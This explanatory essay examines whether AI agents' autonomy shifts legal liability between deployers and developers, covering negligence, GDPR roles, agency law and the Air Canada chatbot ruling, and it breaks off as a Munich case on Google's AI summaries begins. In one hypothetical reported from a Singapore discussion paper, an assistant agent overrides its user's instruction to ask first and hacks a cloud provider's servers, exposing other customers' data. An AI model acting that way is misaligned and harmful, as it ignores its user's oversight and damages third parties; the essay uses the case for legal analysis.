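# Does an AI agent's autonomy shift legal responsibility from its deployer to its developer?

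## Who answers for an AI agent, and why control matters

An AI agent is a software system built on an AI model that plans and takes actions towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction. Unlike a conventional program, which follows rules that a programmer wrote in advance, an agent works out its own steps. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, gives the example of an agent that books a holiday by choosing a destination, searching for rooms, keeping to a budget and buying the tickets through a web browser. An agent's behavioural autonomy is the degree to which it, rather than a person, selects the steps, tools and data.

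Many legal rules place responsibility on whoever has de facto control of an activity, meaning actual power over how it is carried out, whatever a contract says. An AI agent's autonomy makes these rules hard to apply, because neither the business that deploys the agent nor the company that developed it chooses each step.

In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) imagines a hospital that relies on an agent to schedule treatments and assign operating rooms. The agent wrongly moves a critical cardiac patient down the list, and the patient dies. Nobody at the hospital or the company that built the agent chose to move the patient.

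In that case the agent does its assigned job badly, but an agent can also do something far outside its job. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives a hypothetical example. The paper draws on a working group of more than 20 lawyers, academics, officials and company representatives. In the example, a user, Alice, tells her personal assistant agent to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. She has also taken the sensible precaution of telling it to ask her before any high-impact action. Her card details are in a document held by a cloud storage company whose service is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into the company's servers. The break-in prolongs the outage and exposes other customers' files, and some of those customers later lose money to identity thieves. According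 to its written reasoning, the agent classed the hack as high-impact and would normally have consulted Alice, but it overrode her instruction because she was asleep and the class might fill up. The working group was wary of treating such text as a true record of why an agent acted.

### The possible defendants

Four roles recur in such cases. The developer trains the model or builds the agent. Often one company trains a general-purpose model, and another adds instructions, tools and an interface and sells the result. The deployer is the organisation that uses the agent for its own purposes and sets its permissions, like the hospital. The user gives the agent particular tasks, and the injured third party, like the patient, may not know that an agent is involved. IMDA's fuller list has separate entries for suppliers of tools and of agent-building platforms. One company can hold several of these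 roles, and the roles can be hard to tell apart. The working group briefly considered treating Alice as a deployer, because she set the agent's goals and limits, before deciding she was a user.

An AI agent cannot be a defendant because it has no legal personality, the status that allows a human being or a company to own property, owe duties and be sued. An overview in Solicitors Journal concludes that courts must therefore attribute liability "upstream", to a recognised person or company. Courts have done this with simpler software. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led trading programs to conclude sales at about 250 times the market rate. To decide whether one side had known of the mistake, the majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal looked to the programmer's state of mind when writing the software. But that software was deterministic, so the programmer had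 in a sense settled its response beforehand. IMDA treats as open whether the same reasoning could apply to an agent, which may make choices that neither its programmer nor its user contemplated.

Legislators could change this starting point by granting AI systems legal personality. The Law Commission calls this a "potentially radical option" and doubts that current systems are advanced enough to warrant it. It would also require, among other things, a way to identify each system and a way to punish one that committed a crime, according to passages quoted in Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*. Unless someone also gave the agent assets or insurance, a judgment against it would leave the patient's family with nothing.

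### How a person or company becomes liable

Suppose a bakery's delivery van knocks down a cyclist. If the driver was looking at a phone, the driver is liable in negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care and so causing foreseeable harm. The bakery must pay too, even if it chose and trained the driver well, because it has vicarious liability, which makes one party liable for another's wrong because of their relationship, even without any fault of its own. If instead the brakes failed because of a defect, their manufacturer may be strictly liable, meaning that it must pay however carefully it ran its factory.

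A regulatory duty is an obligation that a public authority enforces, such as a duty to have the van inspected every year. The authority can fine the bakery for missing an inspection even if the van never hits anyone. Contractual recourse is a right to recover money under an agreement. If the bakery has compensated the cyclist, it may be able to recover the money from a garage that promised to service the brakes but did not.

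The cyclist is not a party to that service agreement and ordinarily cannot sue under it. The bakery and the garage also cannot use it to take away the cyclist's claim. This limit matters for AI agents because the companies that make and use them rely on contracts to settle who bears much of the risk. The terms of use in Alice's case leave her responsible for whatever the agent does, but the cloud storage company never agreed to those terms.

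Autonomy strains negligence law the most, because a defendant can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because courts generally ask whether the type of harm was foreseeable, not exactly how it happened. In IMDA's example, a company that deploys a trading agent may not foresee that it will steal from other people's accounts, but it can certainly foresee that a trading agent may cause financial loss. This distinction can be hard to draw, though. The working group thought it arguable that hacking was such an abnormal escalation for a personal assistant that the resulting losses were too remote to recover.

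If no ground of liability applies, the victim bears the loss rather than the deployer or the developer. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a panel of judges, barristers and academics, accepted this in a non-binding statement on English law in July 2026. The panel expects strict product liability to apply mostly to AI inside physical products. In other cases, it said, if no one is at fault, "the risk of harm lies where it falls" (quoted in Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026).

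### What "shifting" responsibility can mean

The claim that autonomy shifts responsibility from deployer to developer is ambiguous between three outcomes, and they differ a lot in practice.

- Release: the deployer drops out. The patient's family can sue the developer and has no claim against the hospital.
- Addition: the developer becomes liable as well. The hospital is as exposed to the family as it ever was, and the family has a second company to pursue.
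- Recourse: the hospital pays the family and then recovers some or all of the money from the developer. The final bill moves, but the hospital still has to find the money first, and it loses out if the developer is insolvent or has capped its liability by contract.

Release is the only one of these that frees the deployer from victims' claims. It may also leave the family worse off, because they would have to sue a distant software company instead of a local hospital.

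Commentary on AI liability does not always distinguish adding liability for the developer from releasing the deployer. The UKJT thought it "highly likely" that "a developer and/or deployer" would be liable for harm from an AI system acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports this as a finding that more autonomy makes the developer's liability more likely. That may well be right, but the quoted sentence names both parties, and the "and/or" leaves open how the loss divides between them. The sentence is decent evidence that autonomy adds liability for the developer, but no evidence that it releases the deployer.

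IMDA's working group discussed a recourse scheme in which several companies in the supply chain would share strict liability to the victim. One of them, chosen for its financial strength or its closeness to the events, would pay the victim immediately and then seek contributions from the others. The group recognised that choosing this company would be difficult. It also suggested that each company's level of control could help determine its share, which raises the question of what counts as control over an agent.

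### Three kinds of control

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection regulator, the AEPD, says that an "autonomous agent's behaviour is essentially determined by three factors": the developers who design and tune the system, the team that deploys and configures it, and the user who sets its objectives and the tools it can reach. This usefully corrects the idea that agents simply act on their own. But the list groups influence by who exercises it, so it helps to ask separately what each party controls.

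One kind of control is over the agent's dispositions, which include how reliably it follows instructions, what it refuses to do, and how it responds to obstacles. Training largely determines these. The company that trains the model chooses the data and the training method and runs the safety tests, and a hospital that buys the finished product has little control over any of this.

Another kind of control is over the agent's setting, including its permissions, its tools and the human oversight around it. The hospital can decide which patient records the agent may read and whether it may move an operation without a nurse's approval. But this power is usually divided. The developer chose which tools to connect and whether to include an approval step, and a deployer has much more say over a custom system than over one it bought off the shelf. Users also have some control, though sometimes only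 a little. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) discusses a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months from an investment of $100,000. That user sets the goal but specifies almost nothing about how the agent should reach it.

Another kind of control is deciding whether to use the agent, for a particular task or at all. The Spanish list understandably omits it, because it determines whether the agent acts and not how, but it still matters legally. The hospital could have kept human schedulers for cardiac surgery and given the agent only routine appointments, and IMDA's working group thought that a deployer's choice of use could itself fall below the standard of reasonable care. Model developers also have a little of this control, since a company that serves its model over the internet can cut off a customer. It can't do this to a customer who has downloaded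 a model it released.

The model's developer can change how the agent tends to behave but usually knows little about where it will work, while the deployer knows the ward and the patients but cannot retrain the model. The working group nonetheless started from control when it asked what each party should have done to prevent the harm. That is a natural place to start, although a rule that assigns responsibility according to control might also give companies a reason to keep less of it.

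### Whose choice was the autonomy?

People who think about the hospital case tend to be pulled in one of two directions.

On one view, the developer is responsible because its design choices led to the agent's act. Abungu argues that opacity and unpredictability result from developers' "abstraction choices" rather than from the nature of advanced AI. Developers often favour accuracy and efficiency over systems that people can interpret and predict, and they deliberately give up direct control so that the agent can work independently. If courts then excused developers because the agent's conduct was unforeseeable, companies could avoid liability because of the autonomy they had built in. Abungu would have American courts treat it as foreseeable that autonomous agents may injure people through misalignment (pursuing goals people didn't intend), malfunction or misuse. The proposal covers only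 personal injury and would not excuse a careless deployer, such as a hospital.

A developer can reply that nobody yet knows how to build an equally capable agent whose every step is predictable. This reply has some merit, since the Law Commission notes that even developers find it difficult to know why these models produce the outputs they do. But releasing an unpredictable system is also a choice, so the reply narrows Abungu's point more than it refutes it.

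On the other view, autonomy is a risk that the deployer chose to take. Herbosch (2025) writes in *Liability for AI Agents* that for many deployers, relying on an agent is "an active choice". In Herbosch's example, a doctor who uses an agent to read patients' scans could have worked without it, could check each reading, or could trust it blindly, and the risk is very different in each case. Checking every output would prevent nearly all the harm but eliminate most of the savings. A deployer that lets the agent run unsupervised has therefore accepted the risk in exchange for the savings.

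This argument is strongest when the deployer knows what risks it is accepting. Herbosch concedes that a developer that cannot fully predict its system cannot fully inform its customers either, and thinks strict liability is probably the best regime for highly complex applications such as autonomous vehicles. The patient whose scan the agent misreads did not make the deployer's choice. That choice is a good reason for the deployer to bear its own losses and answer to the patient, but a weaker reason for the developer to escape liability.

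Both views assume that someone could have guarded against the harm. Some members of IMDA's working group made this premise explicit. They argued that everyone now knows agents act in unexpected ways, so the unpredictability is itself foreseeable, and that the amount of autonomy an agent gets may be a design choice by some or all of the parties. The two views differ on whose choice should count. Abungu's argument rests mainly on control over the agent's dispositions, and Herbosch's on the decision to use the agent. That leaves the agent's autonomy setting, which both companies usually helped choose. The hospital's choice looks like the important one if it switched off an approval step that came with the product, and the developer's does if the product never had one.

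## Data protection law: an agent that chooses its own data sources

Data protection law assigns responsibility to whoever actually made certain decisions about personal data. The European Union's main statute, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies when an organisation collects, consults, shares, stores or deletes information about an identifiable person. Lawyers call any such operation "processing".

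In an example from the Spanish regulator, the AEPD, an agent detects a trip in an employee's calendar. Without waiting for a request, it contacts several accommodation services and checks the exchange rate, transport routes, weather forecast and news. It then chooses an itinerary, buys the tickets and sends the employee the documents. The employer decided to have an agent arrange staff trips, but nobody there picked the booking sites or decided what to tell them about the traveller.

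Suppose the employee later learns that a booking site she has never heard of holds her passport number and a note that she uses a wheelchair. She can demand an explanation from her employer or from the company that supplied the agent, but each may blame the other or the agent.

### How the GDPR assigns roles

To work out who is responsible, a lawyer would ask a series of questions about each operation that the agent performs.

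1. Does the operation involve personal data? A request for the weather in Lisbon does not, provided the weather service cannot link it to the employee.
2. Who decided why and how the operation takes place? Under Article 4(7), whoever "determines the purposes and means" of the processing is its controller.
3. Did several parties make those decisions jointly? Article 26 makes them joint controllers and requires them to agree openly on who will carry out which duties.
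4. Does a separate organisation handle the data on the controller's behalf? Article 4(8) makes it a processor. Article 28(3) then requires a binding contract, under which the processor may normally act only on the controller's documented instructions.
5. Has the processor begun to determine purposes and means itself? Under Article 28(10) it has then broken the law, and it counts as a controller for that processing.

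The controller has most of the duties. It must have a lawful ground for using the data, tell people how it uses their data, collect no more than it needs, and be able to prove that it has complied. A processor has fewer duties, which include keeping the data secure and reporting breaches to the controller. Regulators can fine either.

The roles also affect who is liable for compensation. Under Article 82, a controller involved in unlawful processing is liable for the damage, but a processor is liable only if it broke one of its own duties or went against the controller's lawful instructions. If both are liable, each owes the injured person the full amount, and whichever pays can recover the other's share. So if the agent's supplier turns out to be a joint controller, it becomes liable alongside the deployer, who remains liable to the injured person but can recover the supplier's share.

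Whether a company is a controller or a processor depends on its actual control over the data processing. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, says in its Guidelines 07/2020 that a company that decides why and how to use the data is a controller even if its contract calls it a processor. A company can also be a controller without seeing the data, for example if it commissions market research and receives only the statistics.

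A processor still has some room for judgement, which the EDPB limits by distinguishing essential from non-essential means. Essential means are the choices most closely linked to the purpose and scope of the processing, such as which data to use, about whom, for how long, and who may see them. Only a controller may make these choices. Non-essential means are practical matters, such as the software and the detailed security measures, which a controller may leave to its processor. In one of the board's examples, an employer tells a payroll firm whom to pay, how much and when, how long to keep the records, and what to send to the tax authority. The firm remains a processor even though it picks its own software and decides which of its staff have access.

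### Who decided which data to use?

The travel agent doesn't fit this division well. Suppose the employer's only instruction is to arrange convenient trips within a budget. To find out when a meeting ends, the agent opens an email thread, which also mentions that a colleague is ill. It looks up the meeting's host on the web. It finds in an old expense claim that the employee uses a wheelchair, and it sends this to a booking site along with her passport number. It then saves everything in its memory for the next trip. The agent has decided which data to use, whose data to use, who receives them and, in effect, how long to keep them. The EDPB reserves these choices to controllers, but the agent made them while carrying out the task.

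The agent cannot be the controller, because Article 4(7) covers only people, companies, public authorities and other bodies. Regulators are unlikely to accept that nobody else determined the essential means, since that would leave no controller. The EDPB wants a broad reading of "controller" to avoid gaps in protection, and Sweden's regulator, IMY, states in guidance for public bodies that there is always at least one controller.

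The AEPD considers the agent itself a means of processing. An employer that uses an agent to arrange travel has chosen how to process the data, just as it would by giving the job to an office assistant. The employer must also decide how much autonomy the agent gets in each type of processing, and must justify and document that decision. The AEPD suggests ways to limit the agent's choices in advance, such as a whitelist of approved services, or requiring human approval before the agent makes a payment or uses stored credentials. On this view, the agent's choices at run time carry out the employer's earlier decision.

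In one of the AEPD's examples, someone needs to find out whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. They could download the whole list, including the names of all the other guests, or ask the organiser about this one person. The regulator deliberately does not specify whether a human or an agent does the checking, because in both cases the amount of data collected depends on how the employer designed the task and what instructions it gave.

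The wording of the EDPB's test gives this answer some support, because most of its examples of essential means are types or categories, such as the type of data, the categories of people the data describe and the categories of recipients. An employer that decides hotels may receive a traveller's name and dates has determined the category of recipient, even if the agent picks the hotel. This reasoning works less well for an employer that asked only for convenient trips. That employer never considered whether the agent should read about a colleague's illness, so saying that the employer decided the matter is something of a fiction.

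However, the EU's Court of Justice has accepted a rather loose connection of this kind. In *Jehovah's Witnesses* (2018), members of the community went from door to door and made notes about the people they met, including their beliefs and family circumstances. Although the preachers chose what to write down and about whom, the Court held that the community was a controller jointly with them. As the EDPB summarises the ruling, the community did not need to have access to the notes or to have given written instructions. It had organised and coordinated the preaching, and it knew in general terms that members were collecting data to spread the faith. An employer that sets up an AI travel agent has usually done more than this. The comparison is imperfect, because the preachers were also controllers and could answer for their own choices. With an AI agent there is no such person, which if anything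 makes it more important to hold the organisation responsible.

### Can the employer blame the agent?

An employer that is the controller may be responsible even for processing it could not foresee. In its February 2025 guidance on generative AI in general, IMY acknowledges that such systems can be hard to predict, but its starting point is that the organisation using one is responsible even when the system processes personal data in an unforeseen way. IMY allows for a possible exception if the organisation expressly rejected a function and clearly instructed the supplier to leave it out.

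The Court of Justice considered a comparable excuse in *juris GmbH* (C-741/21) in April 2024. A lawyer who subscribed to juris's legal database had objected to receiving its marketing, but the company kept sending him advertising letters. It said it had a system for handling objections and suggested that an employee had failed to follow instructions. The Court held that a controller cannot avoid paying compensation simply by pointing to a failure by someone acting under its authority. The controller must ensure that its staff apply its instructions correctly. Under Article 82(3), it avoids liability only if it proves that it is "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage.

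That ruling was about a human subordinate, and an AI agent isn't a person acting under anyone's authority. But it would be odd if an employer could excuse itself more easily by blaming software it chose and configured than by blaming a clerk.

The Swedish exception can be reconciled with *juris* by looking at who received the instruction. Suppose an employer orders an AI travel agent without web search, and the supplier delivers one that searches the web anyway. The fault lies in the supplier's product, and the employer can reasonably argue that it did not choose this processing. Now suppose the employer accepts an agent that can search the web and only instructs it in writing not to. If the agent searches anyway, the employer is in much the same position as juris, which had also given an instruction without making sure it was followed. Neither the Court nor IMY has drawn this distinction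 for agents, but it would give deployers a good reason to restrict an agent technically instead of relying on written instructions.

### Is the supplier like a hired travel agency?

Many employers will buy the agent as a service from a supplier, often the agent's developer, which runs it on its own or rented servers. The AEPD compares this supplier with a travel agency that the employer hires and gives access to the staff calendar. Such an agency would be a processor, so the supplier is one too. The employer should receive the same guarantees whether people or software do the work.

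The EDPB's own guidelines seem to contradict this. They give two examples involving travel agencies, and in both the agency is a controller, not a processor. In one, an agency sends its customers' data to an airline and a hotel chain to book a package, and all three are separate controllers. If they built a shared booking platform and agreed on which data to store and who could see them, they would be joint controllers for the platform. In the other, an agency called ExploreMore arranges trips for individual customers.

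The difference is who the customer is. In *Relationship with travel agency*, Wiewiórowski (2020), the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, answered a question from one of them about the contractor that organised its staff travel. The contractor insisted that it was a separate controller and relied on an earlier version of the EDPB's package example. Wiewiórowski replied that the example concerned an agency dealing directly with travellers. Here the travellers' employer had outsourced a job that its own staff could have done, and the contractor would not have processed the data if the employer had not asked.

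The contractor also argued that travel services were its core business but only a side activity for the institution. Wiewiórowski rejected this argument too, because most outsourcing companies make a living from their clients' side activities, and on that reasoning hardly any of them could be processors.

So the Spanish analogy still holds despite the apparent conflict, at least for an employer that arranges staff travel. It would not cover a travel site that uses an agent to book the holidays it sells to the public, because that site would be a controller, like ExploreMore.

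Wiewiórowski's letter, however, is advice to an EU institution, and he recommends the controller-processor arrangement partly because it gives the institution the most control. A supplier also doesn't become a processor just because its customer is an employer. In another EDPB example, a company books airport taxis for its staff through a taxi firm's online platform. The taxi firm is a controller because its service is more about transport than data, and because it decides which categories of data to collect and how long to keep them.

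According to the letter, a travel contractor differs from the taxi firm partly because handling personal data was a more important element of the contractor's service. But the contractor also set its own retention periods, which is normally an essential choice. Wiewiórowski did not think this made it a controller, because the institution adopted those periods as its own by signing the contract. He added that this presupposes the contractor had fully informed the institution about them.

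That condition is the weak point of the analogy for AI agents. The EDPB likewise expects the controller to receive a detailed description of the service and actively approve at least the essential means. A travel agency can describe its procedures and name the companies it works with, but an AI agent's supplier often can't say in advance which sites the agent will visit. The supplier can say what kinds of site the agent may visit and which details the agent may send them, and it can let the employer restrict both. That is probably enough for the employer to make an informed choice. A supplier that can't or won't provide this information starts to look more like the taxi firm.

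### When a processor goes beyond its instructions

Article 28(10) seems to offer another way for an agent's autonomy to make its supplier responsible. It treats a processor that determines the purposes and means of processing as a controller, so a supplier whose agent picks its own sources might become a controller whenever the agent makes a surprising choice.

The provision fits the EDPB's example well. A company called GoodProductZ gives its customer database to an advertising firm, MarketinZ, which also uses it to develop its own business. MarketinZ becomes a controller for that use because it has added a purpose of its own. The provision fits much less well when an AI travel agent, whose supplier has been told to use only two booking sites, finds both full and sends an employee's passport number to a third.

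The third site is a new recipient of her data, so choosing it may be an essential choice. But the purpose is still the employer's trip, and Article 28(10) fits best when a company has its own purpose for the data. According to the EDPB, going beyond instructions triggers the article only if it amounts to a decision on purposes and means. It is also unclear whether the supplier decided anything. It built or configured an agent that could ignore the list, which may well have been careless, but that is not the same as deciding to send this passport number to this site.

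The supplier may be liable under Article 82 even if it remains a processor, because it processed the data contrary to the employer's instructions. The employer may also be liable, because it must use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, and the EDPB expects it to keep checking those guarantees after signing the contract.

If the employer never gave the supplier a list, the agent has no instruction to exceed, so a claim based on Article 28(10) is hard to make. But vague instructions may make joint control easier to establish, because they leave more of the decisions to the supplier.

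### How a developer becomes a controller

The Court of Justice has developed its law on joint control mainly in cases about the internet. In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), an education company ran a fan page on Facebook. Facebook collected data about the visitors and gave the company statistics. The company could set parameters, such as its target audience, that influenced which data Facebook used, and the Court held that the company and Facebook were joint controllers. In *Fashion ID* (2019), an online clothing shop put Facebook's Like button on its website, which sent visitors' data to Facebook. The shop was a joint controller for collecting and transmitting the data but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards.

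In these cases, Facebook's own responsibility was never much in doubt, and the Court was deciding whether businesses that used its system were also responsible. The rulings are therefore good evidence that the employer of an AI agent cannot avoid responsibility by using a supplier's technology, but less direct evidence that the supplier is responsible too.

They do show what would make it responsible. The EDPB derives the idea of converging decisions from them. Two parties' decisions converge when they complement each other and the processing would not happen as it does without both. The parties need not have the same purpose. Through the fan page, Facebook wanted to improve its advertising and the education company wanted to promote itself. But each party must have its own purpose for processing the data, and the EDPB does not count being paid for a service as one.

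*Russmedia* (2025) extended joint control. An advertisement on a Romanian online marketplace falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The operator removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. The operator had not written the advertisement or chosen whose data it contained. The Court still held that it was a joint controller with the advertiser, because it published advertisements for its own commercial ends, organised how they appeared, and reserved broad rights in its terms to use and pass on what people posted. The operator had to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them, and to check that the advertiser was the person described or had that person's explicit consent.

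*Russmedia* could concern developers because it shows that a company can be a controller of data it did not select, based on how it designed its service and what it wanted from the service. But the marketplace operator in that case had reserved the right to exploit the content for itself. A supplier that uses an employee's data only to book her trip has done nothing similar, so the case does not show that designing an autonomous agent is enough to make a company a controller.

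### Influence or purpose?

The UK has kept broadly the same rules since leaving the EU, and its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has put more weight on the developer's influence. The ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, a consultation that sets out "emerging thinking" and not settled guidance, lists the choice of data sources among the "overarching decisions" that make an organisation a controller. The travel agent's choice of sources sounds very much like such a decision, although the consultation's examples, Wikipedia and particular social media platforms, are sources of training data.

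The ICO's main concern is closed-access models, which customers use through the developer's service and cannot inspect or fundamentally change. The ICO thinks the developer's training choices can partly determine how a deployer will later process data. A deployer that cannot understand or change those choices has little real control, so it should either get the information it needs from the developer or recognise that someone else controls part of the processing. In practice, the ICO considers joint control the likely result, and it thinks many companies describe their relationship as controller and processor when joint control would be more accurate.

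In another of the ICO's examples, which is even closer to the travel agent, a consultancy analyses the queries that people type into a client's search application. The consultancy could be a joint controller if the client gives only high-level instructions and the consultancy uses a lot of its own judgement. A supplier whose agent is told to "arrange convenient trips" is in a similar position, except that software run by the supplier makes the decisions, and the supplier may not be able to predict them.

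The EDPB is more reluctant to treat suppliers as controllers. It accepts that a large cloud storage company may offer a standard service on take-it-or-leave-it terms and remain a processor. It also holds that a weak bargaining position does not relieve a small customer of its duties. A customer that freely accepts the terms and uses the service has accepted full responsibility.

Part of this disagreement is only apparent. The cloud example does not settle what happens when a supplier's product selects the data, because a storage company keeps whatever its customers upload, whereas an agent searches for data itself. But the emphasis does differ, since the ICO asks who can influence the processing, while the EDPB insists that a joint controller must also have a purpose of its own. The ICO mentions that developers and deployers often share objectives, but it doesn't explain what objective a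 developer has in an employee's trip beyond getting paid for it.

The EDPB's test seems the better guide to EU law, because the Court's cases all involved a party that wanted to gain something from the processing. The ICO's approach has the advantage of matching responsibility to knowledge. Under either, the deployer remains a controller in the cases that matter here.

In IMY's *Ansvarsroller enligt GDPR vid finjustering av AI-applikationer* (June 2026), purpose also decides who the controller is. The report concerns fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a narrower set of data. It came out of a three-month pilot in which the regulator advised Eggsplain, a Swedish supplier of AI infrastructure and applications. If a supplier fine-tunes a model on its own initiative to develop its product, that points to the supplier as the controller. If it does so for a customer's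 purposes and on that customer's instructions, that points to the customer as the controller and the supplier as a processor. If they decide together why and how to use the data, they may be joint controllers.

The technical work can be identical in all these cases, and so can the model's behaviour afterwards. IMY therefore looks at each operation separately. A supplier that only installs a server normally has no role under the GDPR, but if it also moves the customer's databases onto that server, it may be a processor. In earlier guidance for public bodies, IMY applied the same reasoning to reuse. It gave improving the underlying model as an example of a purpose that can make a supplier a controller, and added that an interest in selling the system is not enough.

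The Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools*, published on 4 December 2026, describes the regulator's talks with several global technology companies. The companies had planned to train their models on data that agents and similar tools extracted from users' private messages. After what the regulator calls extensive engagement, they committed not to do so. The regulator considers training on private communications a serious intrusion that does not comply with the GDPR.

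The Data Protection Commission was particularly worried about people who write to someone who uses an agent. These people probably do not know that the agent exists, let alone that it can read their messages. The statement does not say who is a controller and who is a processor. But under the EDPB's and IMY's tests, a company that trains its own model on such messages for its own benefit would clearly be a controller for the training, even if it acted as a processor when it read the same messages to help an employee plan a trip.

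### Three versions of the travel agent

In the first case, an employer connects the agent to the staff calendar, a rail company and two hotel-booking services, lists the details that the agent may send to each, and blocks everything else. The agent still has considerable behavioural autonomy, because it finds the trip in the calendar, compares prices, and chooses and books a train and a hotel. But it cannot add a new category of data or recipient, because the employer has fixed these in advance.

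The employer is the controller. A supplier that runs the agent as a service is a processor, but if the employer runs the agent entirely on its own computers, there may be no processor. The rail company and the hotel are controllers of the data they need for their own services. The AEPD explains that services that handle no personal data have no role under data protection law, so a weather service that receives only the name of a city is neither a controller nor a processor.

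If the agent can search the open web and give each site whatever details it requests, the employer is still a controller. It chose open search when it could have used a list of sites, and under the Swedish regulator's default rule it is also responsible for unforeseen processing. If the agent gives an employee's passport number to a booking site that should never have received it, she can claim against her employer without first establishing why the agent picked that site.

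The supplier's position is less certain. It is a processor on the AEPD's analysis, but could be a joint controller on the ICO's approach, especially if the employer can neither see nor limit which sites the agent consults. A supplier in the EU that uses the data only to arrange the trip is more likely to be a processor, since it has no purpose of its own. If a court did find joint control, *Fashion ID* suggests that it would cover only the operations that both companies determined. Those might include the search and the transmission to the booking site, but not what the employer later does with the receipts.

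In the remaining version, the supplier keeps the calendar entries, emails and itineraries and uses them to train a model that it sells to other customers. The supplier is the controller for that training because it uses the data for its own purposes. The agent need not be any more autonomous than before, and could be the one with the fixed list. The employer remains the controller for arranging the trip and, if it agreed to hand over the data for training, for that disclosure.

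If the employer did not agree to the training, Article 28(10) was designed for this situation, and the supplier has broken the law by becoming a controller. If the employer did agree, the ICO would treat the two as separate controllers. That agreement does not make the training lawful, because the supplier needs its own legal ground and the colleagues and hosts who appear in the emails were not party to the agreement. According to the Irish regulator, the training is not allowed at all if the data include private messages.

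The supplier might also save web pages that the agent visited and add them to its training data. This would resemble the activity covered by the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft on collecting training data from the internet. Under the draft, who counts as a controller depends on a case-by-case analysis, and controllers should filter out data they don't need and define precise criteria for what they collect. An agent looking for a hotel does not choose pages by such criteria.

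Training does not always make the supplier the controller. If the employer asks for a private version of the model that knows its travel policy, and the supplier fine-tunes it as the employer instructs and uses the data for nothing else, the employer is the controller for the training too.

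## Agency law: Air Canada's chatbot and Workday's hiring software

Agency law determines when one person's act counts as another's. The person who acts is the legal agent, and the person they act for is the principal. When a shop assistant sells a table, for example, the sale binds the shop and not the assistant.

American courts often follow the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of the case law. It defines agency as a relationship in which the principal and the legal agent both agree that the legal agent will act on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control.

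### Actual and apparent authority

Suppose the shop's owner tells the assistant never to sell a table for less than $400. The assistant has actual authority to sell at $400 or more, because actual authority covers what a legal agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has told or shown the agent.

If the assistant sells a table for $200 anyway, the sale probably binds the shop through apparent authority. The customer reasonably believed the assistant could agree on a price, and the owner created that belief by putting the assistant behind the counter. A customer who overheard the owner's instruction could not rely on apparent authority.

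Apparent authority can also make a principal liable for a legal agent's false statements to customers. Employers are liable for other wrongs too, if employees commit them within the scope of their employment. But the legal agent remains personally liable. If a shop assistant lies to a customer about a table, the customer can sue both the assistant and the shop.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine software that handles a business's sales and sells a product for half its value. Under the Restatement, the software is not a legal agent, because only a person or an organisation such as a company can be one. An agent must consent to serve and owes a duty of loyalty, but a program cannot consent or pay compensation for disloyalty. The Restatement treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it, like a cash register. If the program malfunctions in a way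 that neither its designer nor its user anticipated, the legal consequences for the user are the same as with any other faulty instrument.

This makes it harder for the business to get out of the sale. A shop can argue that a human assistant had no authority to sell at $200, but it can't argue that an instrument exceeded its authority, because an instrument has none. The business could still argue that the buyer knew the price was a mistake, which was the issue in the *Quoine* cryptocurrency case. Desai and Riedl mention a real company whose chief executive honoured the wrong prices quoted by its AI customer service tools, which was probably legally safer as well as more decent.

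### Air Canada's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, takes much the same view of a chatbot without relying on agency law.

In November 2022, on the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced fares to bereaved travellers. According to its chatbot, people who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the chatbot's answer linked to a page stating that the policy did not apply to completed journeys. Moffatt bought full-price tickets there and back, applied for the reduction within a week, and corresponded with the airline for months. An employee admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words", but Air Canada still refused the refund.

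Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot". The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that Air Canada was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. Rivers awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

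Air Canada's argument would also have failed under agency law. A principal is normally liable for what its representatives tell customers as part of their job, so comparing the chatbot to a representative only supports the customer's case. The airline could have avoided liability only if the chatbot were an independent person, and the law does not recognise chatbots as persons.

Attributing the chatbot's answer to Air Canada did not by itself make the airline liable. Rivers treated the claim as one for negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the answer accurate, and that relying on it was reasonable. Air Canada made this easy by offering no evidence about what kind of system the chatbot was and failing to explain why customers should trust one part of its website more than another. An airline with thorough test records might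 persuade a tribunal that a rare false answer from a modern chatbot did not result from carelessness. The answer would still be attributed to the airline, but the customer would need another ground, such as breach of contract, where having taken care is usually no defence.

The decision does not mention who built the chatbot, and Moffatt did not need to find out. If an outside company supplied it, Air Canada could seek recourse under its contract with that company.

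The decision does not bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information, so the case is modest evidence about AI agents that buy things or move files. But Rivers's reasoning does not depend on how the chatbot arrived at its answer, so a more autonomous system on the same website would have been just as much a part of the website.

### Google's AI summaries

Google developed the AI summaries that appear above its search results and offers them to the public, so it is both their developer and their deployer. In May 2026, a regional court in Munich decided whether Google is legally responsible for their content (LG München I, 2026).

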